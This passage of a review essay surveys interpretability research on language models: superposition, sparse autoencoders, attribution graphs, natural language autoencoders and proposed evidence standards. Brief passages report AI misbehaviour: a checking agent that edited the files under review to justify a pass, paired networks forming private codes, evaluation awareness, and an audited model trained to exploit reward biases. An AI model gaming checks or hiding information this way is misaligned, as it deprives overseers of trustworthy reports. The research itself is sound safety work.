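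The 95% is the least impressive result, because even a description as vague as "something religious" would separate most passages about the Gospels from random web pages. Huang and colleagues had set a harder test, which required the neuron to be active on every mention of the concept and on nothing else. The simulation result answers their other complaint, that descriptions had no causal effect. It covers only strong activations, but that matters less if they account for most of the neuron's effect, as the ablations suggest. The written texts are good evidence against the illusion found in BERT, because texts written from a description that fits only the top examples in one corpus should not activate the neuron more strongly than those examples do.

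The choice of texts still matters, because a description that works on ordinary text may fail on unusual inputs, where researchers most want to understand a model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asked which documents Goodfire's conclusions rest on, and proposed testing the descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

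In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it mixes computer security with the Bible, but in both cases it adds the token "John", which the automated description of its activations does not mention. Top examples from a security forum would have suggested a different label for this neuron than top examples from a Bible commentary, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

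In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This tests superposition more directly than counting what activates the neuron. In the pentagon, changing one of the stored numbers to signal A also raises the readings for B and E. If neurons worked this way, they should often contribute unrelated concepts at once, with other neurons cancelling the unwanted ones.

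Shone and Dunlap also found that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts. So a fact can be stored across many neurons without involving unrelated ones.

### Overlap in the residual stream

Superposition may occur elsewhere in a model even if its neurons rarely mix unrelated concepts. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least in well-trained models that are close to full capacity. The stream has much more need for compression. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 numbers per token. At most 4,096 of the neurons' output vectors can be at right angles to one another, so the rest have to overlap.

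Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. The errors in the pentagon are small when features are rare, but they can accumulate over a transformer's dozens of layers. The remaining argument is that a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into separately active parts found fewer parts in the feed-forward blocks than there are neurons. With superposition, we would expect more parts than neurons. This evidence depends on the method finding all the parts.

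In the pentagon example, the toy network applies no nonlinear function to the two numbers it stores, so they resemble the residual stream more than they resemble neurons. Cammarata's case against superposition in neurons therefore does not count against the toy model's most natural application, which is to the residual stream.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe a practical consequence. To see how strongly one component affects a later one, a researcher can multiply the vector that the first writes to the stream by the vector that the second uses to read from it. Because the stream has too few dimensions, this product can be large even when the two components are unrelated. In the pentagon, a component that writes A has a connection of 0.31 to one that reads B, even if A and B never occur in the same text. In Claude 3.5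 Haiku, many connections between learned features went unused across millions of tokens. Turner, Wu and Batson published two months before Cammarata's essay and still regard neurons as polysemantic, but the problem would remain even if every component had one clear meaning, because a researcher who knew all those meanings would still not know which connections matter.

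## Sparse dictionaries and their features

Most researchers who switched from studying neurons to studying learned features in 2023 used sparse autoencoders. These small networks rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list called a dictionary.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The network has two steps. An encoder turns an activation *x* into one number *c*ᵢ for each feature, most of them zero. A decoder then multiplies each feature's direction *f*ᵢ by its number and adds up the results:

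*c* = ReLU(*M x* + *b*)

rebuilt *x* = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ *f*ᵢ

In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used, training minimises

loss = |*x* − rebuilt *x*|² + α Σᵢ *c*ᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and the researcher chooses its weight α. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by using longer directions and smaller numbers.

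Suppose the activation is (3, 4), α is 0.1, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8).

| Numbers for the three features | Rebuilt activation | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 0 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0, 4, 0 | (0, 4) | 9 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

Two of these solutions rebuild the activation perfectly, and the penalty favours the one that uses a single feature. It also favours a value slightly below the correct 5 for that feature, so the method tends to underestimate how active a feature is.

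Researchers hope that if a model builds its activations from a few meaningful directions at a time, the description with the lowest loss will recover those directions. The loss does not measure meaning, so they have to check afterwards whether it did recover them.

### Ratings, descriptions and steering

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and studied a dictionary with 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the feature made Arabic tokens less likely. When the prompt was the numbers 1 to 10, holding the feature at its maximum made the model continue in Arabic script. No single neuron responded mainly to Arabic.

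The team had picked this feature because it was easy to test, so they also rated a wider sample. One author scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. The blind rating guards against favouritism, but the scores are still the judgement of one person on the team. The team had also excluded 460 features that were never or almost never active.

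In a further test of the features' effects, Anthropic's model Claude read a description of when a feature was active and guessed which tokens the feature would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance was 50%. The dictionary had been trained only on activations, with no information about how the model used them, so the result is evidence about the model being studied and not only about patterns in the text.

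Cunningham and colleagues compared dictionary features with other directions in a small model's residual stream, including random ones and those found by two standard statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. They scored 150 directions of each kind by how well an automatically generated description of each direction predicted its activations. Dictionary features scored far higher than the others in early layers, about the same as independent components in layer 4, and hardly higher than the others in the last layer. Their scores were modest even in layer 1, where the first five features ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

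Both papers also measured what the dictionary loses. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, perplexity rose from 25 to 40, so the typical probability of the right token fell from 4% to 2.5%. Bricken and colleagues reported that their dictionary preserved 79% of the feed-forward block's contribution to lowering the loss, and that one 32 times larger preserved 94.5%.

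*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The three dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

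The most famous feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the dictionary was trained only on text. When the team held the feature at 10 times its maximum value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* calls such results compelling evidence that its interpretations of features match how the model uses them. The experiment shows that adding this direction can make the model talk about the bridge. It does not show what the feature contributes when the model discusses the bridge normally, because the feature had been inactive on those prompts and never naturally reaches such a high value.

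The evidence is better for a feature that represents errors in code, because the team both raised and lowered its activation. The feature was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in English prose. When the team raised its activation, the model invented an error message for correct code, and when they lowered it, the model ignored a real bug and predicted the output the program would have produced without the bug.

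### Features that fail to fire

These studies mostly tested specificity (whether the concept is present when the feature is active) rather than sensitivity (whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present). Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure for abstract concepts. Even the Arabic feature was inactive on the prefix "al-", where another feature was active instead.

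In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and colleagues found that such gaps are systematic and called the cause absorption. They studied features for a word's first letter, because the right answer is always known. A feature may seem to stand for "begins with S" yet stay inactive on "short", because a feature for the word "short" has absorbed the information about its first letter.

The sparsity penalty favors merging a general feature into a more specific one. Suppose the model represents "begins with S" as (1, 0) and the rest of the meaning of "short" as (0, 1), so the word's activation is (1, 1). Separate features for the two parts would each have the value 1, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing along (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds the same activation with a value of 1.41. The autoencoder therefore lowers the penalty by learning the combined feature and switching off the general "begins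 with S" feature whenever "short" appears.

To measure absorption, the team found the main features for each letter and looked for words on which these features were inactive even though an ordinary probe could still detect the letter from the activations. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Researchers had hoped that larger dictionaries would be more complete, but their general features can be less reliable. In monitoring, a deception feature could miss certain kinds of deception and still look perfect to someone who inspected only the texts that activate it.

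### Different features from different seeds

If a dictionary recovers units that exist in the model, training it again should give roughly the same features. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries on the same activations, changing only the random starting weights. When the dictionaries had about 131,000 features and were trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs.

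Bricken and colleagues had found much better agreement. Their Arabic feature had a close match (correlation 0.91) even in a second transformer trained from different starting weights. But they had chosen a few clear features and used the kind of penalty shown above, which Paulo and Belrose found more stable than a newer design that keeps a fixed number of features active.

A feature that appears in only one run may still be meaningful, since two incomplete dictionaries can each contain a different part of a larger set. But the result does rule out treating either dictionary as the list of the model's concepts. Cunningham and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2023, when reconstruction worsened smoothly as they made the dictionary sparser, and no point marked a single correct decomposition. Joshi and colleagues similarly hold that a low reconstruction error shows that the features are one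 workable set of coordinates, not that they are the only one.

### Random baselines

Heap and colleagues (2025) tested sparse dictionaries in much the same way that saliency maps had been tested in 2018. They trained dictionaries on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and found that the automatic description scores were about as good as for trained transformers.

This seems to contradict a control in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The team had shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained a dictionary on the result. Many features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "span", and the team could not make sense of most of the others. Both results can be right, because a random network still gives different tokens different activations, and a description like "active on the word *file*" gets a high automatic score. The score measures whether a short description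 predicts a feature's activity, so a high score is not evidence that the model learned the feature.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the other common measure, reconstruction, on artificial data. They built activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of sparse autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they recovered were common ones. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing nearly every rare concept, including, perhaps, those that matter most for safety.

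They also trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models while holding parts of each dictionary at or near random values. The table compares these baselines with normal dictionaries, and the best possible score is 1.

| Measure | Normal dictionary | Constrained baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
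| Targeted editing of facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The scores cannot show that a dictionary has found the model's own features, but they also do not show that trained features are no better than random ones. In the strongest baseline, each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. It could still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with some meaningful direction, whereas two random directions in the smaller Gemma model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The baseline's encoder could also learn freely when each feature should be active, and automatic descriptions depend on when features are active.

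### Probes and prompts as competitors

Other researchers tested whether dictionaries help with practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on dictionary features and on ordinary activations, using 113 datasets. Dictionary features cannot add information to the activations, but they might make it easier to learn from poor data. The team therefore tested settings with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. Classifiers trained on dictionary features did better on some datasets, but adding them to the set of available methods did not consistently improve results.

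In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure on a safety task. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts and tested them on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, including jailbreaks. Ordinary linear probes did almost perfectly, but probes restricted to a few dictionary features generalised worse. Training the dictionary on conversations closed about half the gap. The team then deprioritised research on sparse autoencoders.

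AxBench, a benchmark from the same year, tested steering, the use that made the Golden Gate feature famous. Researchers steered two Gemma 2 models towards given concepts, and a language model rated the results from 0 to 2 for whether the text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt averaged about 0.89, compared with about 0.17 for dictionary features. Dictionaries were also worse at detecting concepts than one of the simplest methods, which takes the difference between average activations with and without the concept.

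These comparisons show whether steering a model requires a dictionary, which the early papers had left open. The Golden Gate demonstration did not test a competing method, so it could not show that a dictionary was needed to make a model talk about a bridge.

### Two replies

Peng and colleagues (2025) argued that the critics had tested dictionaries on the wrong task. When a researcher already knows the concept and has examples of it, a probe can learn it directly. A dictionary is useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for, since it needs no labels. This distinction explains most of the negative results above, but it doesn't solve the problem of the missing rare directions, because concepts that nobody suspects are often rare.

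Researchers usually choose a feature for steering by the text that activates it, but such a feature may have little influence on what the model writes. Arad and colleagues (2025) scored features separately for how well they matched their input and how well they promoted related output, and rarely found a feature that did well on both. Dropping features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective, about as good as some methods that learn from labelled examples. AxBench had therefore understated what dictionaries can do, although even tripling its score of 0.17 for them would leave them well below prompting.

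### Attribution graphs

A dictionary for one layer lists features without showing how they produce an answer. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this in 2025 with attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt. They first trained a related kind of dictionary, a cross-layer transcoder, to predict the feed-forward blocks' outputs from their inputs. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the predicted output of that layer's block and all later ones.

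The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt they add whatever is missing:

block output = Σ contributions of features + error.

They also freeze the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values in the original run. Every feature's input then becomes a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. An arrow in the graph represents one of these contributions, which is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight.

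With the error terms included, the graph reproduces the model's output by construction, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right. Researchers test the explanation by changing features in the original model and checking whether the rest of the computation responds as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas leading to "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an intermediate step that isn't stated in the prompt, though researchers often have to push features well beyond their usual values in such experiments.

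The error terms have arrows leading out of them but none leading in, because the dictionary does not describe how the model computed them, so the graph cannot explain anything important they carry. Without corrections for individual prompts, Ameisen and colleagues' replacement network agreed with the original model's most likely next token only about half the time. Because attention is frozen, the graph can show that a head moved information from one word to another but not why it attended to the first word. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

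### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers replaced the list of features with ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The verbaliser receives an activation *h* and writes a few paragraphs *z*. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

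|*h* − reconstructor(*z*)|².

As with sparse autoencoders, the loss does not require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers first trained the pair on summaries written by Claude, because in some early runs without this step, the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. The finished systems explained 60 to 80% of the variance.

The explanations often contained false statements about the text the model had read, and longer training did not reduce them. General themes were more reliable than details, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used the explanations to form hypotheses and checked them in other ways:

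- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the team to suspect faulty training data. They then found translated English prompts paired with untranslated answers.
- A calculation tool, rigged by the researchers, returned 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph agreed.
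- The explanations mentioned "rabbit" before the model wrote a line of verse ending in that word. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related edits, rebuilt both activations and steered the model with the difference. About half of the new lines ended in "mouse" or "house".
- Instructions asked for an odd number but described a reward for even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steering in the same way produced more odd numbers than a random direction did.

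The discovery about training data is the best of these, because it was confirmed by evidence other than activations. The rabbit experiment could have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. The reward experiment avoids that objection because the edit did not specify a number. However, its results depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce them on the public version of the model.

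They also used the method to detect when a model represents, without saying so, that it is being tested. Nobody can observe this directly, so the team varied conditions that should affect it. The explanations mentioned testing more often on evaluations than in ordinary use. These mentions became more or less frequent when the researchers steered the model in the corresponding direction, and tended to be less frequent when the prompts were more realistic. These results support comparisons between situations, but do not show how strongly the model represents that it is being tested.

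### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation. A false description can pick out its target, as when a party guest successfully points out "the man drinking champagne" although his glass contains cider. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev. The system's explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but linear probes classified the same activations better.

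Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims in the explanations that a released system produced for activations in Qwen 2.5 7B. Dingeto replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative and measured whether reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims, even though the explanations as a whole reconstructed the activations well. The 2% is a minimum, because the method also missed most cases of a topic that the activation was known to contain. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto hid the content words, so it seems to depend on the general subject and very little on the details.

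In all five standard training runs in a small artificial setting, the two networks developed private codes, in which false wording carried information that helped the reconstructor. A reconstructor that had not been trained with that verbaliser made little use of the wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tested their own systems for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording but weaker evidence against false claims that keep their meaning in translation.

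Despite these faults, the method did well in an audit of a model that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers. AI agents using natural language autoencoders could identify this as the root cause of the model's behaviour without access to the training data. Agents using sparse autoencoders found features for particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea connecting them. This counts somewhat against Peng and colleagues' defence of dictionaries, because the task was to discover something unknown. The comparison was uneven, though, because the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model and so had some of its knowledge, while the sparse autoencoder learned only from general text.

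In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built audits with known answers for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. In one, the model had to identify the native language of an essay's author, and it usually did better when reading explanations of its own activations than when reading the essay. Another used questions with a misleading hint, and the task was to determine whether the hint had caused a wrong answer, which the researchers could check by removing it. Scores on every audit they tracked rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, the hint scores stopped improving, and explanations became worse at revealing when a book was written or how the model had solved a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction kept improving.

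Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding true claims directly. Doing this throughout training made the explanations vague and evasive. Adding the reward only for a final 50 steps made the claims substantially more accurate, but the method then detected fewer of the concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations.

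## How the field has tried to set and enforce common standards

Most of the tests described so far came from researchers who doubted a particular result. No organisation sets rules of evidence for interpretability, and until about 2023 two communities studied language models with little contact between them.

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the first community to natural language processing, where researchers had analysed linguistic structure in networks since 2016. These researchers held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and in 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave interpretability its own conference track. The second community began with image classifiers. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from work on saliency maps, and first used the term publicly in articles by OpenAI researchers on the website Distill. Some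 of these researchers moved to Anthropic, turned to language models in 2021 and published their work as web articles. Until mid-2023, most research in this community appeared on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some members opposed formal publication because they feared it would advance dangerous AI capabilities.

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newer community repeated the older community's debates about whether correlation is enough, whether to study simple features or whole subnetworks, and how flexible the mapping from activations to concepts should be. Reading lists in popular tutorials began with work from 2021 or 2022. One influential guide credited activation patching to Meng and colleagues, although Vig and colleagues had used it two years earlier. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that one paper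 ignored about five years of relevant work, including better baselines.

Venue seems to have affected which earlier work people knew about more than how strict they were, though this is an interpretation, since Saphra and Wiegreffe do not compare how often each community ran controls. A reviewer at a language conference in 2020 would probably have known about control tasks and could have asked for one, while a forum post did not need a reviewer's approval. Language researchers were comparing probes on trained and random networks by 2018, but Heap and colleagues did the same for sparse dictionaries only in 2025. Strict work also appeared outside conferences. Bricken and colleagues had already tried a dictionary on shuffled weights in a web publication, Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence in another, and causal scrubbing, one of the strictest tests of a circuit, began as a forum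 post. The pipeline claim about BERT, meanwhile, appeared at a leading conference with trends judged by eye.

The effect of funding on standards is less clear. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities linked to effective altruism gave millions to mechanistic interpretability, and they think money and attention led language researchers to adopt the label. They give no evidence that funders asked for particular checks.

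### Falsifiable claims and a shared benchmark

Leavitt and Morcos made an early call for common rules in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020). Using saliency maps and single neurons as examples, they argued that researchers relied too much on intuition, and asked them to turn intuitions into hypotheses that an experiment could refute. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges that causal and mechanistic work comes closer to this standard, but that its hypotheses are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable. A fully falsifiable claim would need a stable causal unit, predictable effects of interventions and clear criteria for failure. Sparse dictionaries whose features change with the random seed do not provide a stable causal unit.

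By 2025 the two communities were writing about standards together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) brought together 29 researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities, and listed validation, baselines and stress tests among the unsolved problems. A few months later, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a project with Wiegreffe as one of its three leaders, proposed a benchmark for comparing methods on the same models, prompts and measures. For its main tasks, the team chose two because researchers had studied them heavily, indirect object identification and arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question because researchers had not. Entrants cannot see the final test questions.

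The benchmark's circuit track scores methods instead of individual circuits. Each method ranks a model's connections by importance, and the organisers build circuits of ten sizes, from the top 0.1% of connections to all of them. They measure faithfulness at each size, where a circuit scores 0 if it matches a fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the intact one. One score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, which rewards finding components that help with the task. The other is the area between that curve and 1. A perfect method gets 0, and a method whose circuits score 0 until they include half the connections and 1 after that gets 0.5. This second score also penalises circuits that outperform the model, as the GPT-2 circuit did on prompts that repeat both names. Mueller and colleagues separated the two because earlier papers had used "faithfulness" for both.

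Random rankings scored between 0.68 and 0.75 on the second measure. The best method overall, which averages several gradient estimates of each connection's effect, scored between 0.00 and 0.22. Ablating every connection exactly gave the best result for indirect object identification in GPT-2 (0.02) but a poor one in Qwen2.5 (0.49). In a network that the team had trained to contain a known circuit, exact ablation was worse than random ranking at identifying the right connections. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time does not reliably predict what happens when several are ablated together.

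In the second track, entrants say where a model represents a variable and in what coordinates. One such variable is the carried digit in addition, which is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If an entrant has located this digit correctly, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The table shows the percentage of such swaps that had the predicted effect in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

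| Coordinates | Answer position, colour questions | Answer position, science questions | Carried digit | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 77 | 74 | 54 | 58 |
| Single numbers in the activation | 66 | 69 | 47 | 53 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 58 | 55 | 38 | 50 |
| Whole activation | 46 | 47 | 35 | 47 |

Distributed alignment search did best, as expected, because it is the only method that learns its coordinates from the variable in question. The next two rows are a fairer comparison, since the team used the same procedure to select numbers and features. Features did worse. As with other negative results on dictionaries, the researchers knew the variables in advance, so the benchmark does not test whether dictionaries help find unknown ones. Evidence for a carried digit was weak in Llama and no better than chance in Gemma 2, so these models may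 not carry digits at all.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a public competition based on the benchmark, in which nonlinear methods substantially improved results on the second track. The improvement may mean that models store some variables nonlinearly, or that the flexible maps did part of the computation themselves, which Sutter and colleagues had shown is possible. Hidden test questions prevent a map from succeeding by memorising the answers, but it can still learn the task.

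### The dead salmon

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues want every interpretability method to be tested on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism, such as a network with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues had already used random networks to test saliency maps. Méloux and colleagues call a method a dead salmon if it finds an explanation in such a system. The name comes from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

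The researcher applies the method to the trained network and to *B* networks with the same design and random weights. If *r* of the random networks score at least as well as the trained one, then

*p* = (1 + *r*) / (1 + *B*).

Twenty random networks are enough to give a *p* of 0.048 if none matches the trained one. For a method applied after training, this test doesn't require retraining the network under study.

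Méloux and colleagues tried the test on probes, using 100 random networks each time. Probes for sentiment on IMDB did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed. The team also predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. For comparison, they kept its trained word vectors and randomised the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance, and the activations after the randomised layers still explained 38%. The trained model's last layers did better than the randomised ones, but much of the information a probe uses there was already in the word vectors.

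A layer that fails the test may still contain the property, as Méloux and colleagues stress for parts of speech, because the test measures only whether the property is easier to read from the trained network than from a random one. They also list milder controls, such as randomising a single block or using a partly trained network, each of which tests something different.

Several explanations can also pass the same test. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. With everything outside the circuit set to 0, A alone, B alone and the pair all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the network output 1, which rules out B alone because that circuit ignores A. Doing the same to B rules out A alone, leaving only the pair. More varied interventions can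 settle the question in this toy case, but Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows in advance which interventions will do so in a large network. Until someone finds them, they want researchers to report all the explanations that fit.

### Proposals of 2026

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should name the causal quantity behind each claim before choosing an experiment. A researcher who calls a circuit the key mediator of a behaviour has usually shown only that ablating it changes the output on the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues also want researchers to state which alternatives the evidence leaves open. Their example is a kind of autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts differing in certain concepts. It provably recovers those concepts under its assumptions, but it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs.

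Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, would turn a similar idea into a rule for conference submissions. They borrow it from econometrics, where authors who claim a causal effect state the assumptions under which their data would reveal it. An interpretability paper would have to:

- say in the abstract whether its claim is causal
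- name the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim
- number its assumptions in a separate section
- test each main assumption or say what would count against it
- explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

One such assumption in activation patching is that the patch does not activate a normally unused pathway in the network. The diagonal patch that Makelov and colleagues constructed violates this assumption.

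Lin and Liu audited published papers to show the need for the rule. They report that none of 30 papers had a section on such assumptions, and that between 19 and 26 offered a measure such as faithfulness as causal support without stating the assumptions. However, the coders read only the titles and abstracts of those 30 papers, so they could not tell whether a paper had such a section. One coder searched the main text of just ten papers and found no such section, although six discussed their assumptions in part. In the larger audit, the two coders agreed on how to classify whether assumptions were disclosed in only 57% of cases.

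The audit also shows how a rule about headings can overlook what a paper reports. Lin and Liu fault Wang and colleagues' study of indirect object identification for not stating that its circuit contains every relevant pathway. But Wang and colleagues had made completeness one of their criteria, tested it and reported that their circuit fell short. Lin and Liu also give the circuit 10 attention heads instead of 26, and criticise the study for not engaging with an objection that Makelov and colleagues raised a year later. The proposed rule is still reasonable because it could make assumptions easier to find, but the audit is weak evidence of how often authors ignore them.

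Stating assumptions helps only if someone checks them after publication. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the dispute over networks that compose permutations. Two peer-reviewed papers disagreed, and readers learned that each was partly right only when a third was published. The paper proposes a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms at any time, and link each claim to the evidence and other claims it depends on. Much of this information already exists but is scattered across forums and chat servers. For instance, one author's later doubts about causal scrubbing scores appear only in comments under a post. Lan and colleagues want guidelines to develop from such discussions, and warn against treating them as a checklist that certifies a study. The platform depends on people volunteering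 to use it.

To check research with less human effort, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a system of AI agents that reads a study's report, runs its code and tests whether its findings hold on new data or models. They applied it to 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 written by people. Over 90% failed at least one check of reproducibility. Many of these failures were missing packages or code that crashed, which makes a result hard to check but doesn't show that it is false.

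Other failures affected the conclusions. One AI-written replication of the work on indirect object identification reported strong support for a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another study claimed a circuit was important although ablating it did 0.73 times as much damage as ablating a random one. One of the human-written projects lacked the code for its probes and its tests against attacks.

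The agents found 67 of the 87 problems that human judges found, plus 51 others. They usually took less than half an hour on AI-written studies and about an hour on human-written ones, while the judges averaged 2.2 hours. When the agents could not run code, their agreement with the judges fell from over 80% to about 45%. But the judges were three of the paper's authors, with only one assessing each study, and the agents marked an item as failed if it failed in any of three runs. In early trials, the checking agent sometimes edited the files under review to justify a pass. Bai and colleagues have good evidence that running code exposes errors that reading misses, but their failure rates are a poor guide to published papers because two thirds of the sample was AI-generated.

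### Usefulness as the test

All these proposals assume that researchers should aim to explain the model correctly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from complete explanations during 2025. Neel Nanda and his colleagues announced the change that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which proposes measuring progress on proxy tasks, measurable problems that stand in for a safety goal. It recommends that researchers try simple methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and design new ones only when those fail. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work this way.

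Task performance is strong evidence that a method is useful, but it cannot show whether a claim about mechanism is true. For instance, ROME's success at editing facts led researchers to wrong conclusions about where the model stores them.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the change but warns that the more researchers optimise a proxy, the more likely it is to diverge from the goal. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger Yogesh wants researchers to choose openly between understanding the machine and improving a metric. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody could have foreseen the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories before the theories existed. Méloux and colleagues share the pragmatic outlook but point out that a test of usefulness also needs a random baseline and an estimate of uncertainty. Joshi and colleagues add that causal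 analysis can help predict when success on a proxy will carry over to new conditions. These last two suggestions would make measurements of usefulness more informative, and none of the replies is a reason to stop measuring it.

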